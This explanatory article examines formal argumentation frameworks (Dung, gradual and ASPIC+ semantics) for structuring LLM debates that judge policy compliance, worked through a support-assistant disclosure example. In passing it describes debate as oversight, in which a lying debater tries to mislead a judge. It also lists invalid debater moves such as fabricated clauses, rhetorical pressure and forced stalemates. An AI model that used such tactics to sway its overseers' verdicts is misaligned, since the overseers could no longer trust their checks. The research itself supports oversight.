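# Formal argumentation frameworks as a structure for AI debates about policy compliance

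## Deciding policy compliance by argument

A formal argumentation framework is a mathematical model of a dispute, made up of a set of arguments, a record of which arguments count against which others, and a rule that determines which are accepted. Researchers in artificial intelligence, including those who work on law, have studied such models for more than thirty years, but applying them to the conduct of AI systems is newer. Large language models (LLMs) now decide whether outputs and actions comply with written policies, and one proposal for improving those decisions is to have two models argue each case before a judge. Formal argumentation would give that debate exact rules. It is an open question whether those rules would improve the verdicts, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

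### Policies, cases and verdicts

A policy here is a written set of rules, with exceptions, for what an AI system or a document may and may not do. Adjudication means deciding, with reasons, whether a given case complies. The case can be a chat message, an image or an AI agent's trajectory, which is the log of the steps it took. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, write the task as v = J(π, τ), where a judge J receives a policy π and a trajectory τ and returns a verdict v, either safe or unsafe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, split the judge's work into understanding the case (what kind of content it is and how severe) and then applying the policy to it. A wrong verdict can come from either step, and the verdict alone does not show which step failed.

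LLM judges took over this work because they can apply a new policy without being retrained. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an older safety classifier learns from thousands of examples labelled by people, without being given the policy behind the labels, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone may download, take the policy and the content as input and return a classification with their reasoning, so a developer can rewrite a rule and apply it at once. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute. However, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model reasoning from the policy. OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send to the slower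 reasoning model.

The other reason is volume. Claude Code, a coding agent, sends the actions it proposes to a classifier that blocks destructive ones. This has been the default on several subscription plans since August 2026. Before that, users approved actions by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor inserted one plainly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier caught it 89% of the time. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

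Developers use the same kind of judge to measure their own models. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. They wrote 596 prompts, each with a short rubric, and gave a grader model the Spec, the rubric and the response. The grader scored each response five times for compliance, from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Ahmed et al. (2026), in *SpecEval*, audited 16 models from six developers in a similar way, using each provider's own model as judge, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%.

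Social media companies are moving in the same direction, and their decisions affect billions of users, according to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, has asked the public how companies should audit such systems and handle appeals. Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the AI systems miss nuance and that users now find it harder to get wrong removals corrected, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta answered that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do. Both statements can be true, because a lower average error rate doesn't help a person whose post was removed and who cannot find out which step went wrong.

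Some of the newest AI judges give no reasons for their decisions. Microsoft's Decision-1 scores the options in a choice without writing or reasoning (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*). Musubi's small model applies a plain-English content policy in under 50 milliseconds and returns a yes or a no (Сизов, 2026, *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*). Such speed is useful for screening, but anyone appealing a decision has no stated reasons to contest.

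### Debate before a judge

The proposal to have AI systems argue before a judge comes from a different problem, that of supervising a system whose answers people can't check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

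Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement defeats the one before it. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali.

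Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. If an agent may hand it one piece of evidence x to check, it can settle those in NP, where the answer is yes when some x exists that makes H(q, x) accept. A debate alternates the two sides:

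∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, Alice has an opening move that lets her answer any reply Bob makes, and so on until H accepts. If the number of turns can grow as a power of the question's length, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger. So a weak judge could in principle oversee much stronger debaters. Real debaters do not play perfectly and real judges are not algorithms, and Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy.

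The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit. Given six pixels chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The honest player's success therefore depended largely on the liar being unable to change its answer and on neither player being able to forge a pixel. In a debate about compliance, the clauses of the policy and the entries in the log can play a similar role to the pixels, provided that somebody checks the quotations.

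Using debate to judge compliance changes how it works. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, after which the agents can answer without debating. In adjudication, the debate happens at the time of judgment, and its record has to support the verdict. Irving and colleagues also let agents choose what to argue for, and even agree, so none is forced to lie. A compliance debate with assigned sides gives one agent the wrong side in every clear case, which makes misleading moves part of its job.

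In the 2018 game, a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, a rule that keeps the debate to a single line. This rule does not suit policies with exceptions. If a disclosure falls under two independent exceptions and one of them fails, the other still permits it, so a person or program must keep track of which arguments remain.

The judge is the other weak point. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and that a judge might not follow the debate well enough for the honest debater to win. LLM judges have a similar problem. Alloula and colleagues found that they tend to keep their own sense of what is unsafe when the stated policy differs from it. Later debate protocols come with proofs about what honest debaters can achieve, but those proofs also depend on assumptions about the judge.

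### A running example

A company's policy forbids its AI support assistant from disclosing account data, except to a customer whose identity the assistant has verified. A fraud hold on the account cancels that exception, and a supervisor's approval lifts the hold. A customer calls and passes the identity check. The account is under a fraud hold, but the log shows a supervisor's approval at 14:02. At 14:05 the assistant reads out the last four transactions. Did the assistant comply with the policy?

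Four arguments cover the case.

| Argument | Content | Counts against | Verdict once this argument is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant disclosed account data, which is a violation | – | Violation |
| B | The customer was verified, so the exception applies | A | Compliant |
| C | A fraud hold was on the account, so the exception does not apply | B | Violation |
| D | A supervisor approved, so the hold no longer counts | C | Compliant |

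The verdict reverses with each row. A judge that overlooks D or stops after B can assess every argument it considers correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, or reach the right one only by luck. These arguments are defeasible, meaning that each gives a good reason for its conclusion but can be overturned by further information.

Deployed policies have a similar structure. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code classifier sets out prose rules in four tiers of precedence. Hard denials block an action unconditionally. Soft denials block it unless an "allow" rule makes an exception or, failing that, the user explicitly requests that exact action. For example, a direct request to force-push a named branch counts as permission to overwrite its history, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. The classifier receives the rules as natural language and applies the order of precedence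 itself.

### Three properties of a good verdict

People who build such judges want them to be accurate, but many policy cases have no agreed right answer, so the builders also look for properties they can test without one.

A consistent judge meets three conditions. First, it returns the same verdict each time it is given the same policy and case. Weng and colleagues measure failures as jitter, the share of disagreeing pairs among three identical runs with the model's deliberate randomness switched off. Second, it treats equivalent policies alike. Two policies are equivalent if they agree in force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and implied threshold. To isolate the effect of wording, Weng and colleagues subtract the jitter from the rate at which verdicts flip under an equivalent rewrite. The difference reached 9.1% of verdicts for the judges they tested. Third, its verdicts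 move in the right direction when someone makes the policy stricter or more lenient. Weng and colleagues check this because a judge that ignored the policy altogether would pass the rewording test perfectly.

The last part is coherence across rules, which requires verdicts on one case under several rules to rest on the same account of the facts and of how the rules relate. If the judge finds, when applying the disclosure rule, that the supervisor's approval lifted the hold, it cannot treat the hold as still in force when applying a password-reset rule to the same call.

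Auditability means that a person can inspect each step behind a verdict and challenge it. Contestability is the stronger requirement that a challenge to a particular step leads to a recomputed verdict. A free-text explanation does not guarantee this. Suppose the judge's explanation includes the sentence "the supervisor approved the disclosure", and the customer's lawyer shows that the approval was for another account. The verdict does not change automatically, because there is no fixed link between that sentence and the outcome. One can run the judge again, but it may not take the correction into account.

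Resistance concerns invalid moves, which make a favourable verdict more likely without giving a reason that the policy and the facts support. In the running example, the agent defending the assistant might repeat B in three different phrasings, dwell on how distressed the customer was, or cite a clause that does not exist. None of these moves should change the verdict, but D should. A judge must still respond to valid arguments to count as resistant, just as it must apply the policy to count as consistent.

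### The case for formal structure

In a hybrid system, a language model produces the arguments and identifies which ones count against others, and a symbolic solver computes which arguments are acceptable. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind in which each argument is linked to its source passage, so that a reader can check whether the model invented it. When a user adds an argument, removes one or changes its strength, the solver recomputes the whole graph. In the paper's medical example, the system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition effectively. If a physician then adds that the patient has a contraindication, the recommendation can change.

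NeSyDebates, a project led by Francesca Toni at Imperial College London and Ken Satoh at Japan's Center for Juris-Informatics, applies this approach to policy violations. The name is short for "neuro-symbolic debates", and neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with symbolic programs. The project runs from January 2026 to March 2031 and is funded by the British and Japanese research funders EPSRC and JST, according to Demetriou's *NeSyDebates*. The team plans to extract machine-readable arguments from descriptions of how people or systems have broken policies, regulations and laws, then apply those arguments to new cases to detect, explain and prevent violations. It will test the method on legal documents and image generators. According to the APSS Lab's *NeSyDebates*, the British side has a grant of about £1.6 million and includes a Cambridge law professor, Felix Steffek, and its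 first listed publication is a 2026 workshop paper on contestable safety judgments.

The reasoning behind such systems comes down to four premises.

1. A system can put policies and arguments into formal form faithfully.
2. The formal semantics, meaning the rule that determines which arguments are accepted, picks the arguments that ought to win.
3. Computing the outcome outside the model removes variation and the pull of rhetoric.
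4. What is left to the model is easier to do and easier to check.

The case depends on all of them. If only the first fails, for example, the procedure is stable and inspectable but applies the wrong policy.

Such a failure can be hard to see. Suppose the model records the supervisor's approval as a reason that counts directly against A, when in the policy it only lifts the hold. The verdict in the running example is still "compliant", so testing that case would not reveal the mistake. But if the caller has not passed the identity check and a supervisor has approved lifting the hold on the account, the correct verdict is a violation, because no exception applies. The faulty graph permits the disclosure. A hybrid system also chains tasks together, and Vasileiou and colleagues point to evidence that models which do well on separate argumentation tasks do worse when the tasks are chained, because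 errors carry over from one to the next.

The second premise looks safe for A to D, where each argument has at most one attacker and the last has none. It looks less safe when two arguments attack each other, or when five weak considerations oppose one strong one. Different semantics then give different answers, and somebody has to judge which answer the policy's writers would accept. Vasileiou and colleagues leave it to people to recognise when a formally valid conclusion is unacceptable in practice.

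Half of the third premise is true by construction. A deterministic solver always returns the same result for the same graph, and rhetoric cannot affect that result directly because the solver receives only arguments, relations and perhaps numbers. But a model draws the graph, and if it notices the fraud hold on one run and misses it on the next, the verdict still varies. If a debater persuades the model to record an exception that the policy does not contain, the solver will apply that exception. Only experiments on whole systems can show how much this variation and rhetoric still affect the verdicts.

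As for the fourth, "Was the customer verified?" does seem easier to answer than "Did the assistant comply?", and a person can check the answer against a single line of the log. How much this helps depends on the policy. If a rule depends on whether a risk was "clear and significant", nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether that phrase applies, and the model still has to judge that with or without an argument graph. Checking also takes time, and Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting a system's arguments takes people longer than doing the work themselves.

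## Which arguments stand: attack graphs and graded strength

The case for formal structure assumes that a formal semantics accepts the arguments that ought to win. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen semantics, in two families. Extension-based semantics pick out sets of arguments that can be accepted together. Gradual semantics give each argument a strength, usually between 0 and 1. A standard semantics from each family gets the fraud-hold case right, but small changes to the case can make the two give different results.

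### Dung's framework

Most of this work builds on a model that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung wanted an exact account of the idea that, roughly, a statement is believable if someone can defend it against every counterargument. To study this in general, Dung left out the content of the arguments and kept only which arguments attack which.

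Take any set S of arguments in the framework.

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument if, whenever something attacks that argument, a member of S attacks the attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

The characteristic function F takes a set and returns every argument that the set defends:

F(S) = {a : S defends a}

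An argument without attackers needs no defence, so F(∅) is the set of unattacked arguments. Applying F again adds the arguments that this set defends. In a finite framework, repeating this step eventually adds nothing new, and the resulting set is the grounded extension. It is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension.

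In the running example, A is the argument that the assistant violated the policy, so the verdict is "violation" if A is in the extension. B (the customer was verified) attacks A, and C (there was a fraud hold) attacks B. Before anyone mentions the supervisor's approval, the computation runs as follows:

F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}

The grounded extension is {A, C}, which is a violation. Now add D, the supervisor's approval, which attacks C:

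F(∅) = {D}, F({D}) = {B, D}, F({B, D}) = {B, D}

The grounded extension is {B, D}, which no longer includes A, so there is no violation. D restores B by removing B's only attacker, an effect called reinstatement.

Preferred and stable semantics give the same answers here. Dung proved that a framework with no infinite chain of attacks has a single extension that is grounded, preferred and stable. A finite graph meets this condition if it has no cycles. So if the exceptions in a policy form a hierarchy, and nothing in the evidence creates a loop, all of Dung's semantics give the same result.

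When an attack graph contains cycles, the choice of semantics can change which arguments are accepted and how hard it is to compute them. Dvořák and Dunne collect the known complexity results in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*.

| Question | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does at least one extension contain this argument? | P-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
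| Does every extension contain it? | P-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this set an extension? | P-complete | coNP-complete | in L |
| Does any extension exist? | always | always | NP-complete |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is as hard as any problem in the class. Problems in P and L have fast algorithms. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. In coNP, a "no" answer, rather than a "yes", has evidence that is quick to check. Π₂ᵖ is a level harder than NP and coNP. To show that some preferred extension leaves an argument out, one has to find an admissible set without the argument and show that no larger admissible set contains that set, which is itself a hard problem.

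Computational difficulty matters little for one case with a handful of arguments. Four arguments have 16 subsets, and a program can try them all. Thirty have about a billion, but programs can translate many of these problems into logical formulas and pass them to existing solvers, which are often fast in practice. The grounded extension can be computed efficiently without a solver, which is an advantage if one graph has to cover a whole policy or a long log.

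### A disputed approval

Suppose a second system recorded the supervisor's decision at 14:02 as a refusal, which gives us an argument R. D and R attack each other, because the supervisor can't have done both. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty, and so is the grounded extension. Dung's Nixon example has the same form. One argument concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker, and the other concludes that he wasn't, because he was a Republican.

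Preferred semantics returns two extensions, {B, D} and {A, C, R}. The assistant complied according to one and broke the policy according to the other. A cautious reasoner accepts only arguments that are in every extension, so it accepts none here. A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that is in at least one extension, so it accepts both A and B.

*The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (van der Torre and Vesic, 2017) defines a labelling in which an argument is "in" if all its attackers are out, "out" if at least one attacker is in, and "undecided" otherwise. Under grounded semantics, all five arguments are undecided.

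When A is undecided, a compliance system that reports a violation only if A is in will clear the assistant, while one that reports compliance only if A is out will fail it. Both rules look natural, and they agree whenever A is decided. A system with only two verdicts therefore has a default for undecided cases, whether or not its designer noticed. Choosing one of the two preferred extensions is worse, since nothing in the framework favours either, and the choice might differ from run to run.

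It is better to return "undecided" as a separate verdict, along with the conflict that caused it. Here two records of the same decision conflict, and somebody can ask the supervisor. When there is no time to ask, as when a classifier must block or allow an agent's next action, the policy needs an explicit default. Which side should lose an undecided issue depends on who has the burden of proof, which the attack graph does not specify.

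### Self-attack, odd cycles and reinstatement

Mutual attack is a recognisable stand-off, but critics have used stranger structures to argue that Dung's semantics sometimes accept the wrong arguments or too few.

An argument can attack itself. Suppose the log contains the supervisor's approval and no refusal, but also a note in which a supervisor writes that supervisors' notes in this log are unreliable. The argument from this note, X, attacks D because the approval is itself a supervisor's note, and X attacks itself for the same reason. No conflict-free set can contain X, and only X attacks X, so no conflict-free set can defend D against it. D is therefore undecided, and so are C, B and A. The grounded extension and the only preferred extension are both empty, and there is no stable extension. A debater who is about to lose could use such an argument to force a stalemate.

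The effect is wider under stable semantics. Van der Torre and Vesic show that one self-attacking argument, even one unconnected to the rest, leaves the whole framework without a stable extension. If an auditor put a day's cases into one graph, a single self-attacking note would leave every case without a verdict.

One remedy is to delete self-attacking arguments before computing anything. Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht proposed a subtler one, weak admissibility, under which a set need not defend itself against an attacker that could never be accepted. This makes {B, D} acceptable despite X, which seems right. Dauphin, Rienstra and van der Torre analyse weak admissibility in *A Principle-Based Analysis of Weakly Admissible Semantics*.

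Odd cycles are harder to dismiss. A policy might rank its legal-request rule above its privacy rule, its privacy rule above its customer-service rule, and, through a drafting slip, its customer-service rule above its legal-request rule. If all three rules apply to one request and call for different responses, the arguments from them attack each other in a circle. The grounded extension and the only preferred extension are then both empty, and no stable extension exists. A circle of two arguments, however, has two preferred extensions, and it is hard to see why an odd number of rules should make such a difference.

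A semantics called CF2 removes the difference. It returns three single-argument extensions for the triangle, just as it returns two for a pair. However, none of the triangle's extensions can defend the argument it contains.

Dung thought that a framework with no stable extension needed no repair. He imagined three people who can marry each other, where the first loves the second, the second loves the third and the third loves the first. No stable marriage is possible among them, so the framework for this problem correctly has no stable extension. This is a good reply for policies, because three rules that outrank each other in a circle are a fault that the policy's author should be told about, and a semantics that picked one rule anyway would hide it.

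Reinstatement can restore an argument in full when its defence justifies only part of it. In the running example, the supervisor's approval lifts the hold, so the verification exception applies again in full. Suppose the policy instead said that approval permits the assistant to disclose only the balance of an account on hold. The approval (D) would still defeat C, the argument that the hold rules out any exception. That would reinstate B, the verification exception, which covers all account data. The grounded extension would be {B, D}, and the assistant would be cleared even though it read out four transactions that nobody had authorised it to disclose.

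Defenders would answer that the graph is wrong. An approval limited to the balance is also a reason against applying B to transactions, so D should attack B as well. With this attack added, the grounded extension is {A, D}, which means a violation. That reply seems correct. Giving up reinstatement instead would not have helped much, since seven of the fifteen semantics that Van der Torre and Vesic list do not guarantee it, and six of those seven would still return {B, D} for the faulty graph. But the difficulty is now in drawing the graph correctly, and in a hybrid system a language model draws it.

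### Choosing a semantics by its principles

Dung accepted that nobody could prove his theory correct, and thought that only convincing examples could support it. As examples, he showed that several existing logics for reasoning with exceptions are special cases of his framework, and that the framework captures the solutions of known problems in game theory and stable matching.

As the number of semantics grew, examples became a poor way to choose between them, because each new semantics handled its own examples well. *On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics* (Baroni and Giacomin, 2007) proposed comparing semantics by general principles instead. Van der Torre and Vesic extended the comparison to fifteen semantics and twenty-seven principles. They liken it to the study of voting rules, where there are also many rules to choose from and no example settles which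 is best. Five of the principles matter particularly for compliance.

| Principle | Grounded | Preferred | Stable | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence: an extension defends all its members | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reinstatement: an extension contains everything it defends | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Abstention: if one extension accepts an argument and another rejects it, some extension leaves it undecided | yes | no | no | no |
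| Directionality: only arguments with a path of attacks to an argument can affect its status | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Crash resistance: no isolated group of arguments can wipe out the results for every other framework | yes | yes | no | yes |

Directionality, for instance, guarantees that a dispute about the password-reset rule can't change the verdict on the disclosure unless a chain of attacks connects them. Grounded semantics satisfies all five principles and is quick to compute, which makes it the natural default for judging compliance. It also rejects circular defence, in which two arguments defend each other. But it often leaves arguments undecided. Ideal semantics also gives a single extension, which always contains the grounded one and sometimes includes more arguments, but it is harder to compute.

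These principles describe how a semantics treats a given graph. *A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics* (Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues, 2020) introduced principles about the effects of adding or removing a single attack. Under any reasonable semantics, some of these changes must alter which arguments are accepted. For example, if a language model lists the approval but misses that it attacks C, the grounded extension becomes {A, C, D}, which reverses the verdict.

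### Graded strength

In Dung's framework, an argument that nobody attacks is accepted, however weak it is. D therefore settles the case whether the approval is a clear entry with the supervisor's name or an illegible note. This is awkward in a debate with a limited number of turns, because the last speaker can make a poor argument that the opponent has no turn left to answer.

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a base score τ(a) between 0 and 1 for each argument a, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. A gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength σ(a). *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual two-step method. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers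 and supporters into one number, and an influence function uses that number to adjust the base score up or down. If the graph has no cycles, a program can compute all the final strengths in a single pass, starting from the arguments that nothing attacks or supports.

A common choice is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016. It combines the attackers of an argument a into v⁻ and its supporters into v⁺:

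v⁻ = 1 − ∏ (1 − σ(b)), over all b that attack a

v⁺ = 1 − ∏ (1 − σ(b)), over all b that support a

If the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters, the strength falls from the base score towards 0. Otherwise it rises towards 1:

σ(a) = τ(a) − τ(a) · (v⁻ − v⁺), if v⁻ ≥ v⁺

σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) · (v⁺ − v⁻), if v⁻ < v⁺

With one attacker b and no supporters, this reduces to σ(a) = τ(a) · (1 − σ(b)). Give every argument in the running example a base score of 0.8. Without D, the strengths are:

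σ(C) = 0.8

σ(B) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16

σ(A) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.672

With D at 0.8, C falls to 0.16, B rises to 0.672, and A ends at 0.8 × (1 − 0.672), or about 0.262. If a strength of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance, the verdicts match those of grounded semantics. But reinstatement is now partial: B recovers to 0.672 rather than its original 0.8, because C still has some strength. If every base score were 1, every strength in a graph without cycles or supports would be 0 or 1, and the arguments at 1 would be exactly the grounded extension.

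DF-QuAD has a known weakness. If one attacker has strength 1, v⁻ is already 1 and more attackers add nothing. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, give the example of an argument with two attackers and one supporter, all at strength 1. The attackers and the supporter cancel out, so the argument keeps its base score. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) traces several failures of this family of semantics to this kind of saturation.

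Quadratic energy semantics avoids saturation by adding strengths up. It first computes the energy of an argument, the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers:

E(a) = Σ σ(supporters of a) − Σ σ(attackers of a)

σ(a) = τ(a) − τ(a) · h(−E(a)) + (1 − τ(a)) · h(E(a))

Here h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) when x is positive, and 0 otherwise. An argument with base score 1 falls to 0.5 under one attacker of strength 1 and to 0.2 under two, whereas DF-QuAD reduces it to 0 after the first. With h, every additional attacker has some effect, even when the attackers are many and weak, which is not always desirable.

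It also means that a single attacker can at most halve a base score. The table shows how this affects the final strength of A in the running example, with every base score at 0.8.

| Arguments in play | Grounded semantics | A under DF-QuAD | A under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | compliant | 0.160 | 0.488 |
| A, B, C | violation | 0.672 | 0.646 |
| A, B, C, D | compliant | 0.262 | 0.564 |
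| A, B, C, D, R | undecided | 0.444 | 0.592 |

Under quadratic energy, the supervisor's approval correctly lowers A from 0.646 to 0.564, but the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 is still "violation". Raising D's base score to 1 lowers A only to about 0.542, so the verdict stays the same. A valid policy exception is supposed to be enough on its own to defeat a charge. If one exception can at most halve the charge's strength, and an approval can only partly restore the exception, then a chain of good arguments becomes too weak to change the verdict.

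### What a strength of 0.5 means

A threshold of 0.5 is common in practice. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) both use language models to generate arguments about a claim and count the claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5. Whether this threshold makes sense depends on what the strength scores measure.

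A threshold on DF-QuAD strength has a clear meaning in one setting. Suppose each argument's base score is the probability that it is sound, arguments are sound or unsound independently of one another, and unsound arguments are removed from the graph. If the graph is a tree that contains only attacks, the DF-QuAD strength of an argument A is exactly the probability that A belongs to the grounded extension. A threshold of 0.5 then means "more likely than not", and an organisation that wants stronger proof before finding a violation can set it higher.

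The equivalence requires independent arguments, and two arguments that rest on the same log entry are not independent. Supports and cycles also break it, and Alfano and colleagues treat probabilistic argumentation as a separate approach, whose exact computation can be very hard. The scores must also be probabilities. In the system of Ng and colleagues, a model rates each argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity by choosing one of seven labels, from "certain" to "uncertain", and a fixed table turns the label into a number. The choice of numbers can change the verdict. If the label that all four arguments receive stands for 0.6 instead of 0.8, A ends at 0.456 without D, and the assistant is cleared although nobody has answered the fraud hold. This result is correct if 0.6 really is the probability that each argument is sound, but arbitrary if 0.6 is only the number someone chose for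 "fairly certain".

The disputed approval is more troubling. D and R are evenly matched, and grounded semantics leaves everything undecided. DF-QuAD gives A a strength of 0.444 and quadratic energy gives it 0.592, so the assistant is cleared under the first method and convicted under the second. Neither number reflects any evidence about which record is right. Because D and R form a cycle, the program also has to repeat its updates until the strengths settle, and Yin and colleagues note that sometimes they never do. If D and R both have base scores of 1, DF-QuAD switches them between 0 and 1 forever. A continuous version of the update solves this in all known cases, but it would still return a number for a tie instead of a warning.

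A defender of gradual semantics can reply that the semantics doesn't include a threshold and that strengths are meant to be compared, so A can be compared with B. In every row of the table where grounded semantics gives a verdict, A is stronger than B exactly when the verdict is "violation", under both quadratic energy and DF-QuAD. When the approval is disputed, A and B come out equal, as they should in a tie. The comparison also gives the right answer when every base score is 0.6. But it relies on the base scores being similar. If the log proves the disclosure beyond doubt, so that A starts at 1, and the identity check has a base score of 0.6, quadratic energy gives A a final strength of 0.735 and B 0.6. The verdict is then "violation", even though nobody has attacked the assistant's exception.

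The defenders can also appeal to principles. Alfano and colleagues list twelve for gradual semantics. Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve, while DF-QuAD satisfies only seven. One that DF-QuAD fails is weakening, which requires an argument to lose strength when its attackers outweigh its supporters. (Alfano and colleagues report that DF-QuAD also fails monotonicity, while Yin and colleagues report that it passes, probably because the first paper uses a stricter version in which every extra attacker must make a difference.) Quadratic energy is the better semantics by this list, but at the usual threshold it is the one that gives the verdict that the assistant broke policy even after a valid approval.

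Other semantics show the same gap between principles and policies. The restricted Euler-based semantics satisfies ten of the twelve principles, but an argument with a base score of 1 stays at 1 whatever attacks it, so no exception could excuse a disclosure that certainly happened. Alfano and colleagues also criticise quadratic energy, because seven attackers against five supporters have the same effect as two attackers against none, and they propose new semantics that take the totals into account. This is a sensible improvement for discussions in which both sides offer many reasons. In a dispute over a policy with exceptions, however, a valid exception should be enough to defeat a charge, and none of the twelve principles requires this.

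The difference is clearest when an argument has support. Suppose the case without the approval also includes an argument V, with a base score of 0.8, which supports B by saying that the customer also answered two security questions. Under DF-QuAD, V cancels C exactly, so B returns to 0.8 and A drops to 0.16. Quadratic energy also returns B to 0.8 and leaves A at 0.488. Both methods clear the assistant even though the fraud hold is still in force. Better proof of identity would answer an attack that cast doubt on who the customer is, but the hold switches off the exception for verified customers, however well verified they are. A graph with only one kind of attack arrow can't express this difference, which is visible only in the rules that produce the arguments.

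## Rules, exceptions and priorities

A formal model can distinguish an attack on a rule from an attack on the evidence only if it represents the internal structure of arguments. Structured argumentation builds each argument from premises and rules, and a program derives the attacks from that structure. The person or language model formalising a policy therefore writes facts and rules instead of specifying each attack.

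### How ASPIC+ builds arguments

ASPIC+ is a standard framework of this kind, and it grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes it as a framework for specifying systems, because its users choose the logical language, the rules and the preferences.

The user supplies a knowledge base, which is the set of statements that arguments may use as premises, and two sets of rules. Premises are either axioms, which no argument can attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to attack. When a holds, a strict rule, a → b, guarantees b, while a defeasible rule, a ⇒ b, creates only a presumption in favour of b. An argument is a tree of rule applications that leads from premises to a conclusion, and each smaller tree inside it is a sub-argument.

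An opponent can attack an argument in three ways:

- Undermining contradicts one of its ordinary premises.
- Rebutting contradicts a conclusion that it draws with a defeasible rule.
- Undercutting gives a reason why one of its defeasible rules does not apply.

Undercutting requires a way to refer to rules, so each defeasible rule can have a name. If r names a rule, ¬r means that the rule does not apply. Strict steps cannot be attacked, because anyone who accepts a and the strict rule a → b has to accept b. An opponent of b must therefore find fault with whatever led to a.

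Preferences determine which attacks count as defeats. An undercutting attack always counts as a defeat, and a rebutting or undermining attack does too unless the premise or sub-argument it targets ranks strictly above the attacking argument. The arguments and defeats then form an ordinary Dung framework, and grounded semantics or an alternative determines which arguments are accepted.

### The fraud hold as a set of rules

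The running example needs four premises and four defeasible rules. "Disclosed" is an axiom because the log establishes it and neither side disputes it. "Verified", "hold" and "approved" are ordinary premises.

r₁: disclosed ⇒ violation

r₂: verified ⇒ ¬violation

r₃: hold ⇒ ¬r₂

r₄: approved ⇒ ¬r₃

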